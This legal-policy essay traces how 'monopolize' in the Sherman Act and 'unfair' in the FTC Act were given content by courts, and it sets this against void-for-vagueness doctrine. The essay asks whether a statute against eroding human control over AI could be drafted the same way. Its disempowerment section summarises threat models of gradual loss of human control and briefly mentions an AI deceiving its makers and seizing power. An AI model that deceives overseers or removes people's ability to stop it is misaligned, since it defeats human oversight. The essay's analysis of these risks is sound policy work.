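# Broad statutes filled in by agencies and courts, and whether AI law could be drafted the same way

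## Broad legal terms, fair notice and the erosion of human control

Some American statutes forbid conduct in very general terms and leave agencies and courts to work out what the terms cover. The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust law, makes it an offence to "monopolize" a trade. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 forbids "unfair" conduct in business. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prosecutors and judges have developed the meaning of both words over many decades, mostly one case at a time. This approach is appealing for law on artificial intelligence (AI), where conduct can change faster than a legislature can amend a list of forbidden acts. But the Constitution limits it by requiring fair notice, which means that people must be able to tell beforehand what a law forbids or requires.

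### Open texture

The standard account of why general words leave some cases unsettled comes from philosophy. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper on whether observation can ever conclusively prove a statement. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) recounts that his German phrase meant "porosity of concepts". Waismann imagined someone checking the claim that there is a cat next door. The person goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr, but later it swells to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in the way people have used the word "cat" settles whether the animal was one.

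Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a term as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts determine whether the term applies. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upward. Open texture cannot be removed this way, because nobody knows in advance where doubts will arise. "Mother" was clear enough until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Speakers then had to decide the new cases, tolerate several meanings or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

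H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea into law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that a general word needs "a core of settled meaning", surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". Three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he traced the penumbra to two handicaps of human lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want done in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has not chosen between quiet and a child's electric toy car. It never considered the toy, so the judge who rules on it has to make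 that choice.

Hart's examples are much more ordinary than Waismann's giant cat, and some scholars think the two men were describing different things. Zeifert treats the difference as one of degree. That seems right for legal purposes, where what matters is that an open-textured term in a statute has clear core cases but its wording doesn't settle how it applies to new ones.

### Why a legislature may choose a broad term

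All general words have some open texture, but drafters can choose how much of it to accept. Hart compared the rule against killing with the duty to take reasonable care. A flat rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how people judge the act, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. Precautions against carelessness depend much more on the circumstances. For example, "stop, look and listen" is good advice at a crossing, unless the driver has a passenger who is bleeding to death. No list of precautions would fit every case, so the law requires reasonable care and courts decide afterwards what that meant.

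New conduct is therefore the main reason to draft broadly. A second reason is political. Legislators who would never agree on a list of forbidden practices may all vote to ban "unfair" ones. Lists also make evasion easier, since a firm that knows exactly what is forbidden can redesign a practice to fall just outside the definition. Hart warned that a rigid definition can also forbid too much, because lawmakers who adopt one are deciding future cases without knowing what those cases will involve.

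Someone still has to fill in the detail of a broad statute. Hart described legislatures that set a standard such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, then let an expert body make specific rules for each industry, sometimes with no penalties until those rules exist. He also described leaving people to apply the standard themselves, subject to correction by a court. Some of them will learn what the standard required only after they have breached it.

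American agencies and courts do much of this filling-in through guidance, settlements and judgments. Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads a law. It is quick to issue, but unlike the regulations Hart had in mind, it does not itself bind the public. In a settlement, an accused company accepts terms without a full trial. A settlement with the FTC is called a consent order, and one entered by a court is called a consent decree. Either one binds the company that signs it, though competitors' lawyers read it closely for hints about how the law will be applied. A judgment carries the most authority, because a higher court's reasoning controls later cases in the courts below it. It is also the slowest of the three and requires someone willing to litigate.

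### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts strike down laws too unclear to enforce without violating that guarantee. The doctrine took shape alongside the Sherman Act's early cases, and its classic statement came in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors working for the state to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality", with severe penalties that accumulated with each violation. A construction company sued to stop enforcement and won. Two honest contractors could disagree about which of several wages was current and how far the locality extended. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a law is void if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would differ about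 its application.

*Connally* is mostly about notice to the person regulated. The modern doctrine is equally concerned with the officials who apply the law, and the usual citation is *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people in a demonstration beside an Illinois high school in April 1969. The city fined him $25 under an ordinance that barred anyone next to a school in session from willfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its good order. The Court explained that vague laws trap people who had no reasonable chance to know what was forbidden. They also leave basic policy choices to police officers, judges and juries, who may then decide case by case according to their own preferences. A vague law that touches speech does further harm, because cautious people who can't tell what it forbids also avoid saying things it allows.

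Grayned lost on this point, although the Court called the question close, and its reasons are useful to anyone drafting a broad law. The ordinance applied only near schools at fixed times, and only to willful noise that observably disrupted the school's normal work. The phrase "tends to disturb" troubled the justices, but Illinois's highest court had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, so they assumed it would confine the Rockford ordinance to actual or imminent disruption. A narrow reading that saves a broad law is called a limiting construction. The Court contrasted the Rockford ordinance with a Cincinnati one it had struck down the year before, which punished groups on the sidewalk for conduct "annoying" to passersby, something measurable only by asking the people who claimed to be annoyed.

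### What makes the test stricter or looser

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. The factors they weigh come from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a record shop that also sold pipes, rolling papers and novelties, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. Its suit was therefore a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than its application to one party. The Supreme Court ruled against the shop. It said that when a law does not reach constitutionally protected conduct, a facial challenge succeeds only if the law is impermissibly vague in all its applications, and that a business whose own conduct is plainly covered cannot complain that the law might confuse others.

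The opinion then set out what moves the standard up or down:

- Economic regulation gets a looser test, partly because its subject is often narrower and partly because businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before acting.
- The test loosens further if the business can clear up its doubts by asking officials or using an administrative procedure.
- Civil penalties allow more imprecision than criminal ones, since a mistake costs less.
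- Scienter, a required state of mind such as knowing or intending, can soften vagueness by sparing people who had no idea they were doing the forbidden thing.
- A threat to constitutional rights such as free speech is perhaps the most important factor, and it makes the test stricter.

The maximum fine was only $500, but the village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Court was prepared to apply a fairly strict test. The ordinance still met that test. A shop can hardly market goods "for" drug use without intending that use, so the wording itself required scienter, and The Flipside had put books on growing marijuana next to its pipes. The village attorney had issued written guidelines, and when the owner asked which items were covered, the attorney told him to clear one section of the store. Officials' testimony, however, revealed confusion about some items and a heavy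 reliance on police judgment. The Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement but left it for a later case, noting that the village could still adopt narrowing regulations.

That willingness to wait makes gradual elaboration constitutionally possible, and critics have challenged it. Mannheimer (2020), in *Vagueness as Impossibility*, points to a contradiction: if a vague law is bad because it lets officials and judges make the law, it is odd to let them cure it by making more. Publishing a clarification before anyone is punished partly answers this objection because it restores notice, but an unelected body is still making the law. Mannheimer also doubts that scienter helps much, because a person can know every fact about an act and still not know that an indefinite word covers it. He thinks the cases are easier to explain by asking whether compliance was possible. In his reading,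 courts have generally rejected laws that tie guilt to unknowable facts or to someone else's purely subjective reaction, and have generally upheld laws tied to knowable facts or to a community's standards.

Others doubt that the stated tests explain much. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the Hoffman Estates factors "blunt categorizations". Johnson (2023), in *Vagueness and Federal-State Relations*, argues that outcomes depend heavily on whether the law is federal or state. The Supreme Court can narrow a federal statute itself and nearly always does. Johnson counts only two times the Court has instead struck down federal law for vagueness, once in the 1920s and once, over three related provisions, in the 2010s. The Court cannot rewrite a state law, so it must accept the state courts' reading. If Johnson is right, a broad federal law on AI would be less likely to be struck down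 for vagueness than the same words enacted by a state whose courts read them expansively.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually, through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do what people used to do. Most warnings about losing control of AI instead describe a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its makers and seizes power.

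They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, staff and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI supplies the work and the judgment instead. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less need to care what its citizens want. Losses in one system also add to losses in others, since companies that gain from replacing people can spend their gains on pushing policy and public opinion towards more replacement. They think people would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command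 resources or influence outcomes", and that this could be permanent.

Human control can erode without any person or machine intending it. A company that lets AI screen job applicants, choose suppliers or direct investment is trying to save money. A competitor that keeps strict human oversight decides more slowly and has higher costs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose business until it relaxes that oversight or fails.

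This argument is based on incentives rather than a measured trend, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up so far. The step from cheap machine labour to lost human influence is probably shakier, because people who no longer earn wages could still vote, tax and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power would erode those tools too, which is plausible but untested.

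A legislature can worry about the early stages of the forecast without accepting all of it. This narrower concern is the erosion of human control, in which people lose, often in small steps, the ability to review, reverse or stop decisions made by or through AI systems.

The gradual loss of human control is hard to capture in a list of prohibited acts. Suppose a bank uses AI to rank loan applications. A year later, its staff approve the top-ranked ones in batches. Then the bank stops training new employees to assess loans by hand, and eventually the last person who could confidently overrule the system retires. It is hard to say which of these steps a statute should prohibit. A ban on AI in lending would forbid much harmless and useful work, while a rule that a human must sign each decision would let the bank hire someone merely to sign. The problem also extends beyond any one company. *Dimensional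 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it must happen downstream, as AI enters the economy and society.

These are close to Hart's conditions for a general standard. Delegating a decision is usually fine and occasionally dangerous, depending on circumstances that nobody can list beforehand. But the features that make a list unworkable also cause problems for a broad term. If liability turned on a company's contribution to society-wide disempowerment, the company would have to guess at a fact it could not know, much as the Oklahoma contractors did. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court distinguished an imprecise standard that people can still understand from a provision that has no core at all. A ban on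 eroding human control would need a core, which might include knowingly disabling the only means of shutting down a system that runs a power grid, but not the bank's training budget.

Could Congress or a state forbid such conduct in a sentence or two, and let guidance, settlements and judgments fill in the details, without leaving people to guess what is illegal and risk punishment if they guess wrong? The relevant American record begins with the Sherman Act.

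## 1890 to 1921: the Sherman Act and the first vagueness rulings

Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890. Companies were combining into large groups known as trusts, and many people feared the trusts would use their power to oppress individuals and harm the public. Section 1 declares illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of interstate or foreign trade. Section 2 applies to "every person who shall monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of that trade, and to anyone who conspires to do so. Breaking either section was a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. The government could also bring a civil suit for an order to stop the conduct, and most of the important early rulings came from civil suits.

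Congress defined neither "restraint of trade" nor "monopolize", and it created no agency to define them. Read literally, section 1 forbids nearly all business. As Sipe points out in *The Sherman Act and Avoiding Void-for-Vagueness*, every contract restrains trade because the parties can no longer do the agreed business with anyone else without paying for a breach. A farmer who promises this year's wheat to one mill has restrained trade with other mills. Section 2, read literally, would cover a company that won every customer in a market by making the best product.

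### From every restraint to undue restraint

The Supreme Court at first read the word "every" in the Sherman Act literally. In 1889, railroads had formed the Trans-Missouri Freight Association to set common freight rates and penalize members that broke them. The government sued the association and 18 railroads. The *Federal Reporter*, which prints lower-court decisions, records that a lower court dismissed the suit and that the government lost its appeal in 1893, with one judge dissenting. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1897 in *United States v. Freight Association*, usually called *Trans-Missouri*.

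The railroads argued that Congress had borrowed the term "contract in restraint of trade" from the common law, the body of rules that judges develop through their decisions. At common law, courts refused to enforce such a contract only if the restraint was unreasonable. Justice Rufus Peckham replied that lawyers had used the term for hundreds of years for valid contracts as well as void ones, so a ban on "every" such contract covered both. Adding the word "unreasonable" would put into the Act something Congress had left out, he reasoned, so it made no difference whether the association's rates were fair. He allowed that the Act might not apply to a promise by the seller of a business not to compete with the buyer.

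This reading was clear but impractical. In *United States v. Joint Traffic Association* (1898), another group of railroads told the Court that the public had received the *Trans-Missouri* ruling with "surprise and alarm", but they lost too. Peckham was already narrowing the rule, however. In a different case that year, he wrote that an agreement came within the Act only if it had "some direct and immediate effect upon interstate commerce", so one that merely raised the cost of doing business might be lawful.

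The larger change came in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911). The government sued to break up an oil group in which one New Jersey company controlled 37 others by owning their stock. The Supreme Court agreed the group was illegal, but Chief Justice Edward White, who had dissented from the railroad rulings, used the case to change how courts read the Act.

White began with the rule that when legislators use words with a well-known legal meaning, courts presume they intend that meaning. In his account of the history, English judges once refused to enforce any promise to give up a trade, but later enforced promises that were limited and reasonable. A monopoly was originally an exclusive right to trade that the king granted, and people hated monopolies because the holder could raise prices, restrict output and let quality decline. Parliament also punished private traders whose conduct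 seemed likely to raise prices, such as people who bought up grain or cheese to resell it. American lawyers came to use "restraint of trade" for all conduct that they thought had these effects.

White concluded that Congress had meant courts to apply the common law's "standard of reason". Under this reading, which lawyers call the rule of reason, the Act prohibits only contracts and acts that unduly restrict competition, either by their nature or because the circumstances show a purpose to harm the public. For example, a manufacturer who sells a factory can normally promise not to open a rival one next door, but the country's leading manufacturers can't agree to drive a newcomer out of business.

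White also argued from notice, since the Act does not list the contracts it forbids. He wrote that without the standard of reason, courts would have to either apply the Act to all contracts, which would destroy the freedom to make them, or accept that enforcement was impossible "because of its uncertainty". The rule of reason was thus an early and drastic limiting construction.

Congress had also declined to write the rule of reason into the Act itself. The legal database vLex, in *Rule of Reason*, recounts that the Senate rejected a bill to do so in 1909, after a subcommittee warned that the change would "entirely emasculate" the law. President William Howard Taft told Congress the next year that the Act's scope needed no amendment. The Court adopted the rule anyway, which makes it a good example for anyone who objects to unelected officials making law through interpretation.

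The common law also left traders without a fixed rule. Parliament repealed its bans on buying up goods in 1772 and 1844 because it had come to see the practice as good for trade. White accepted that conduct treated as evidence of bad intent in one period could look innocent in another. Traders had a general question to ask about their conduct and many decided cases to compare it with, some of them out of date.

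### The turpentine prosecution

The rule of reason strengthened defendants' vagueness argument. A ban on every restraint is easy to understand, but under a ban on undue restraints a trader has to judge how much restraint is too much and can go to prison for judging wrongly. The officers of a turpentine company made this argument to the Supreme Court in *Nash v. United States* (1913).

The American Naval Stores Company, based in Savannah, Georgia, bought and exported turpentine and rosin. These pine products were known as naval stores because shipbuilders had used them on wooden ships. Prosecutors charged the company, an associated warehouse company and six of their officers with conspiring to drive out competitors. The indictment listed twelve methods, including:

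- bidding down the market so that competitors could sell only at ruinous prices;
- refusing to buy from brokers who would not sign storage and purchase contracts with the company;
- circulating false figures for production and stocks;
- trying to bribe competitors' employees for information;
- selling far below cost.

One of the alleged methods closely resembled ordinary trading. The price in Savannah, the main market, determined what the company paid at certain other ports. According to the indictment, the company bought a large part of its supplies at those ports and almost nothing in Savannah, where its buying would have raised the price. A company is normally free to choose where it buys, but the government argued that this choice was part of a plan to control the trade.

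The trial judge had found the vagueness question difficult. In *United States v. American Naval Stores Co* (1909), the federal circuit court in southern Georgia upheld the charges of conspiring to restrain trade and conspiring to monopolize it "after some hesitancy and much inquiry". Judge Sheppard noted that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether the Act was too uncertain to support a criminal case. He threw out a separate count of monopolizing, so the Supreme Court did not consider that charge on its own in *Nash*. He rejected the count partly because it combined monopolizing with attempting to monopolize. He also doubted that the word "monopolize", with the description that followed it, told the defendants clearly enough what they had to answer.

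A jury convicted five of the officers, including the president, Nash, and acquitted the sixth. On appeal, the five relied on *Standard Oil*. They argued that if only undue restraints were criminal, guilt depended on a question of degree on which honest people could differ. Under that rule, they said, a man might go to prison because "a jury of less competent men" did not share his honest estimate.

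Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the description but denied that it mattered. In many areas of law, he wrote, "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" a question of degree, and the penalty for a mistake is sometimes death. Holmes gave the example of a driver who kills someone. If the driver drove furiously into a crowd, a jury might convict him of murder, however little he expected the result. If he drove negligently down a street, he might be guilty of manslaughter or less, even if he believed he was driving as a prudent person would. In both cases the jury decides afterwards how dangerous the driving was. Holmes saw "no constitutional difficulty" in treating traders the same way, particularly when they risked only "a fine or a short imprisonment".

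The comparison is partly fair, since juries regularly judge degrees of danger and manslaughter law is not considered void for that reason. But almost everyone knows that driving into a crowd may kill people, whereas selling below cost may be an attack on a competitor or a way to clear old stock. Holmes partly conceded this, saying that a wider purpose could turn "ordinary acts of competition or the small dishonesties of trade" into a federal crime, and that prosecutors would need "conscience and circumspection" to avoid inventing such a purpose. Under modern vagueness doctrine, courts are much less willing to rely on prosecutors' good sense.

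The Court still reversed the convictions because of the jury instructions. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict if it found that some of the alleged methods were part of a common plan and were enough by themselves to obstruct trade. One alleged method was giving rosin a false grade and misstating quantities of turpentine. Holmes wrote that this, taken alone, "showed only cheating", and the jury might have convicted on it. The reversal gives some support to the defendants' complaint, since an experienced judge had failed to explain to a jury what the crime was.

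The Act's penalties were mild in law and in practice. Werden (2022), in *Criminal Enforcement of Section 2*, reports that from 1890 to 1955 the maximum fine stayed at $5,000 and courts reserved prison for exceptional cases. Congress has since raised the limits to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual, so Holmes's remark about short imprisonment no longer applies.

### Kentucky's "real value"

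A year after *Nash*, the Court struck down Kentucky's antitrust law for vagueness in *International Harvester Co. of America v. Kentucky* (1914). By Werden's account, this was the first time it had struck down a law on that ground. Holmes again wrote the opinion.

Kentucky banned price-fixing combinations in 1890, and its 1891 constitution required legislators to stop trusts from pushing prices above or below an article's "real value". After tobacco farmers complained that buyers were combining against them, the legislature allowed farmers in 1906 to pool their crops to get a better price. Kentucky's highest court tried to reconcile these laws by ruling that any combination was lawful unless it fixed a price above or below real value. The court defined real value as the market value "under fair competition, and under normal market conditions".

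Courts in three Kentucky counties convicted and fined International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery formed by a merger in 1902. Its prices had risen by 10 to 15 percent since the merger. The company's witnesses testified that the cost of materials had risen by 20 to 25 percent and labour by 27.5 percent, which would suggest that the company had absorbed some of the increase. Kentucky answered that the merger had saved more than the whole rise in costs, partly because the company could get cheaper materials through a subsidiary.

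Kentucky's definition made "real value" sound more exact but no easier to follow. To obey the law, the company had to work out what its machines would have sold for if the merger had never happened and nothing else had disturbed the market, but the merger's savings had still been passed on. Holmes called this "a problem that no human ingenuity could solve". The real value was a price in "an imaginary world", which even the cleverest merchant could not know.

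Holmes then had to explain why *Nash* was different. In the official text, *United States Reports, Volume 234* (1914), he reasoned that the Sherman Act concerned actual conditions, whereas Kentucky's law concerned imaginary ones and so demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess". Under the Sherman Act, as in the law of negligence, conduct shaded gradually from plainly lawful to obviously illegal, and any exact line drawn in advance would be unjust. Conditions in trade were also "as permanent as anything human", and traders had "a great body of precedents on the civil side coupled with familiar practice" to help them stay within the law.

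### "Unjust or unreasonable" prices

In 1921 the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision as too vague. The Lever Act, a food-control law from the First World War, prohibited willfully making "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" when dealing in necessities. A 1919 amendment added a penalty of up to two years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. Prosecutors charged the L. Cohen Grocery Company of St. Louis with selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50.

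In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that threw out the indictment. White wrote that the section "forbids no specific or definite act" and opened "the widest conceivable inquiry". He said it was equivalent to a law punishing any act harmful to the public that a judge and jury found unreasonable. In a companion case, the Court struck down the ban on conspiring to charge "excessive prices" for the same reason.

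White's best evidence was that judges had applied the words differently. A judge in Tennessee told a grand jury about a dealer who buys one lot of shoes at $8 a pair and, after prices rise, an identical lot at $12. The judge said that if the dealer sells them all at $18, he is profiteering on the first lot, even though he will have to pay the higher price to restock. A judge in Washington State told a jury that a seller could charge the current market value plus expenses and a reasonable profit, and that the original cost mattered only as evidence of market value. The dealer might therefore have been convicted in Tennessee for a sale that was legal in Washington. In North Carolina, another judge thought a seller could break the law even while making a loss.

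Officials had also made what White called "persistent efforts" to set a standard of their own so that they could enforce the section. He treated those efforts as further proof that Congress had supplied no standard. His reasoning suggests that official guidance may not save a broad law. Six decades later, in *Hoffman Estates*, the Court did give a village some credit for its attorney's guidelines, but the village's ordinance, unlike the Lever Act's price clause, had a clear core for the guidelines to refine.

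Justice Mahlon Pitney would have avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute more narrowly. He argued that a "rate or charge in handling or dealing" meant a fee for a service such as storage or haulage, not the price of goods. The majority rejected this reading because it thought the words were broad enough to cover sale prices.

### Why the Sherman Act survived

Neither the wording of the three laws nor their penalties explain why only one survived. White read a standard of reasonableness into the Sherman Act, which never mentions one, and ten years later struck down a section of the Lever Act that contained the word "unreasonable". The Lever Act's maximum fine was the same as the Sherman Act's and its maximum prison term was only a year longer, while Kentucky had only fined International Harvester. The Lever Act punished only people who acted willfully, which might have been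 expected to save it but did not.

White explained briefly in *L. Cohen Grocery* that the text or the subject had provided "a standard of some sort" in *Nash* and similar cases. The important question for a new law is where that standard came from. The usual answer is the common law, and this works fairly well for section 1. A lawyer advising a turpentine dealer in 1907 could look up centuries of decisions on restraints of trade, but one advising a grocer in 1919 would have found little on the fair price of sugar. As the Court had remarked in *Trans-Missouri*, an ordinary trader could charge unreasonable prices if customers would pay them.

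Still, the common law probably gets too much credit. Most of the old restraint-of-trade cases decided whether a court would enforce a promise, not whether the person who made it should go to prison. Peckham and White read the same cases and disagreed about what Congress had taken from them. Sipe adds that a criminal statute that borrows a body of law should keep the meaning that law had when the statute passed. The Supreme Court took that view of a federal ban on "involuntary servitude", but it has let the meaning of the Sherman Act change with economic thinking.

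The common law offers even less guidance on section 2. White himself remarked that the common law had never prohibited an individual from creating a monopoly. Werden argues that "monopolize" had no special legal meaning in 1890, and that Holmes's assurance about precedents therefore described only section 1. That seems right, so the courts had to build the law of monopolization largely from cases decided under the Act.

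Holmes's appeal to "familiar practice" is limited because experience helps people follow a broad rule only while their business still resembles the one in which they gained it. The turpentine traders surely knew from experience that bribing a competitor's clerk was not normal business. Grocers had experience of prices too, but they lacked stable conditions. A federal judge in Georgia suggested using the usual peacetime prices as a guide, with some allowance for change, but war and its aftermath had moved prices so far that the old ones were a poor guide to a fair price.

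The idea that a standard must concern real events best explains the Kentucky case, and the Supreme Court still relies on that idea. In 2015 the Court struck down a sentencing provision that required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate its risks. In the same decision, it quoted *Nash* with approval and said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

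The line between the real and the imaginary is less clear than Holmes suggested. Deciding whether an agreement unduly restricts competition also requires some guessing about what the market would have been like without it. And in *Nash* the Court held that the Sherman Act punishes the act of conspiring, so the traders could be guilty before their plan had any effect. The two laws differed mainly in how much people had to estimate. A trader can often tell that an agreement will hurt competition, and roughly how badly, but Kentucky's law required people to estimate a price.

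In *L. Cohen Grocery*, everyone knew what the customer had paid for the sugar, but nobody could say whether to compare that price with the grocer's cost, the market price, the peacetime price or the profits of the whole trade. People need both facts they can check and a reference point for judging them.

### A new term with no cases behind it

A statute against eroding human control would start without old common-law cases or decisions of its own. In that respect it would be closer to the Lever Act than to the Sherman Act as it stood when Holmes ruled in *Nash*. The Sherman Act was 23 years old by then, and its civil cases had supplied most of the precedents he relied on. He could not have offered the same reassurance in 1891. In 1892, judges in Massachusetts and Ohio ruled for defendants in some of the first criminal cases.

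A legislature could copy this sequence on purpose by allowing only civil orders at first and adding criminal penalties once courts had decided enough cases. Early offenders would then escape punishment, which matters if some of the harm is hard to undo.

Drafters could also borrow terms that courts have already interpreted in many cases, such as "reasonable care". But courts know very little about what reasonable care requires of a bank that lets AI rank its loan applications, though they know a great deal about what it requires of a driver. Judges could use the old cases as a guide to how to reason, but the bank would still have to guess how they would rule.

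Drafters have more say over the reference point. A law might judge a company by how much control people would have kept if it had never adopted AI. That measure has the same fault as Kentucky's "real value" standard, because the company would have to describe a world that does not exist. The law might instead judge the company by whether, on a given day, an employee had the authority and the working equipment to stop the system. The company could find that out by testing.

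## 1914 to 1994: how "unfair" in the FTC Act acquired a test

In 1914 Congress outlawed "unfair methods of competition", a broad phrase it chose partly because courts had not yet given it a meaning. For the next 80 years the FTC, the courts and Congress argued over what "unfair" covered and who should decide. In 1994 Congress wrote a test into the statute, but the test applies only to the part of the law that protects consumers.

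### Why Congress refused to write a list

The FTC Act began as a reaction to *Standard Oil*, in which the Supreme Court announced the rule of reason. *The Meaning of "Unfair Methods of Competition" in Section 5* (Averitt, 1980) recounts that Senator Francis Newlands of Nevada called for new legislation the day after the decision. Newlands did not want to leave the lawfulness of each restraint "to the varying judgments of different courts", so he proposed a tribunal like the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. A Senate committee took three months of testimony and reported that nobody could predict how courts would treat many harmful practices.

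Averitt thinks the rule of reason itself bothered the senators less than the general problems of leaving antitrust policy to judges. Cases took years, courts reached different results, and Congress lost control of the policy. The Sherman Act also gave courts little power to act until an industry was close to monopoly.

The first bills of 1914 would have created a commission that only collected reports, investigated and gave advice. Newlands's committee added a ban on "unfair competition" and considered listing the forbidden practices. It decided against a list, adopting the argument of a representative of Illinois manufacturers that there were too many unfair practices to define, and that businesses could invent others after Congress had written 20 of them into law. House members who negotiated the final text added that a practice could do harm in some circumstances and good in others, so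 defining them all would be "an endless task". Hart made much the same argument about general rules more than 40 years later.

At common law, the committee's phrase "unfair competition" mainly meant passing off one company's goods as another's, and Senator James Reed of Missouri feared that courts would read the new Act that narrowly. Senator Henry Hollis suggested separating the two words with another "that will not do them any harm". The final Act therefore forbids "unfair methods of competition". Congress thus deliberately gave up the help of old cases, which Holmes had relied on a year earlier in *Nash*.

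The FTC Act set out a careful procedure and mild remedies. The FTC had to issue a complaint, give at least 30 days' notice of a hearing and put its findings in writing. If it found a violation, it could order the company to stop, but it needed a court to enforce the order. It could not fine anyone for what they had already done. Averitt (2024), in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement*, notes that Newlands defended the absence of "extreme penalties" by arguing that rights and duties under the Act would keep evolving. A company that wrongly judged a new practice to be fair might have to give it up, but it did not risk prison.

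Supporters acknowledged that the new phrase was imprecise. Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa, who had written the committee's critical report on the courts, conceded that the rule of reason would govern "unfair" just as it governed "restraint of trade", but he preferred to trust a commission that was "at all times under the power of Congress". Senator Moses Clapp of Minnesota thought Congress would be abdicating its own job by letting a commission declare conduct unlawful.

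### Cotton ties and penny candy

The FTC soon lost a dispute over who decides what is unfair. Warren, Jones & Gratz, a St. Louis firm, sold jute bagging for wrapping cotton bales and steel ties for binding them. The FTC said the firm refused to sell ties unless the buyer also took six yards of bagging for every six ties, and ordered it to stop. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Gratz* (1920), the Supreme Court held that the complaint described nothing unfair. Justice James McReynolds wrote that it was for the courts, not the commission, "ultimately to determine" what the phrase "unfair methods of competition" included. He added that it clearly did not cover practices that people had never before regarded as dishonest, oppressive or dangerous to competition.

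McReynolds's reading gave traders good notice, because they only had to avoid wrongs that people already recognized. It also defeated much of the Act's purpose, since Congress had refused to list unfair practices because it wanted the FTC to be able to reach new ones.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He pointed out that the Carnegie Steel Company made so many of the country's cotton ties that it could fix their price, and that the Gratz firm was its only selling agent. Many dealers could not get ties anywhere else. A condition that would be harmless between equal traders could therefore force these dealers to take bagging they did not want. Brandeis thought Congress had left the FTC to decide whether such a practice was unfair, and that a court should ask only whether the agency could reasonably have reached its decision on the facts.

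The Court adopted most of Brandeis's position in *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). Keppel made "break and take" candy, which shops near schools sold to children. In one version, each piece cost a cent, and a few wrappers had a cent hidden inside. In another, a piece cost one, two or three cents, and the child learned the price only after choosing. The candy was smaller or worse than ordinary penny candy, but it sold well. Many competitors refused to copy the scheme because they thought it encouraged children to gamble, and they lost business.

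Keppel had a good argument under *Gratz*, since it had not deceived anyone or created a monopoly, and any competitor could have sold candy the same way. Justice Harlan Stone replied that Congress had not limited the Act to "fixed and unyielding categories". He pointed out that the scheme exploited children who could not protect themselves, that the law had long condemned lotteries, and that much of the industry considered the practice unscrupulous. Courts would still have the final say, he wrote, but they should give weight to FTC conclusions based on clear findings and evidence. Stone also warned that the Act did not allow the agency to censor business morals or to protect merchants from competition they merely found troublesome.

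*Keppel* made the statute usable against new practices, but it gave businesses little guidance about which practices were unfair. Stone declined to define "unfair" and did not say whether one of his three reasons alone would have been enough.

### Why the Court accepted the FTC but not the poultry code

In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law that looked rather like the FTC Act. The National Industrial Recovery Act, a 1933 Depression measure, let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the President approved a code, it bound everyone in the trade, and breaking it was a crime. The code for live poultry in and around New York required wholesale buyers to take chickens as they came from the coop. A court convicted the Schechter poultry business on multiple counts, including ten for letting butchers choose individual birds.

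In *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to make laws. This objection is separate from vagueness, but a term with no settled meaning is open to both objections. The FTC Act did not define its main term either, which was a difficulty for the government. The Court gave two reasons for treating the laws differently.

The two laws differed in procedure. The FTC determined what was unfair "in particular instances, upon evidence", after a complaint, a hearing and written findings that a court could review. The Recovery Act required nothing comparable. The laws also differed in subject matter. The FTC dealt with wrongful ways of competing, but a code could include whatever served the Recovery Act's aims, from higher purchasing power to conservation of natural resources. The poultry code set wages and working hours as well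 as rules for selling chickens. The Court was especially troubled that trade groups could write binding law for their own industries, a form of delegation it called "unknown to our law".

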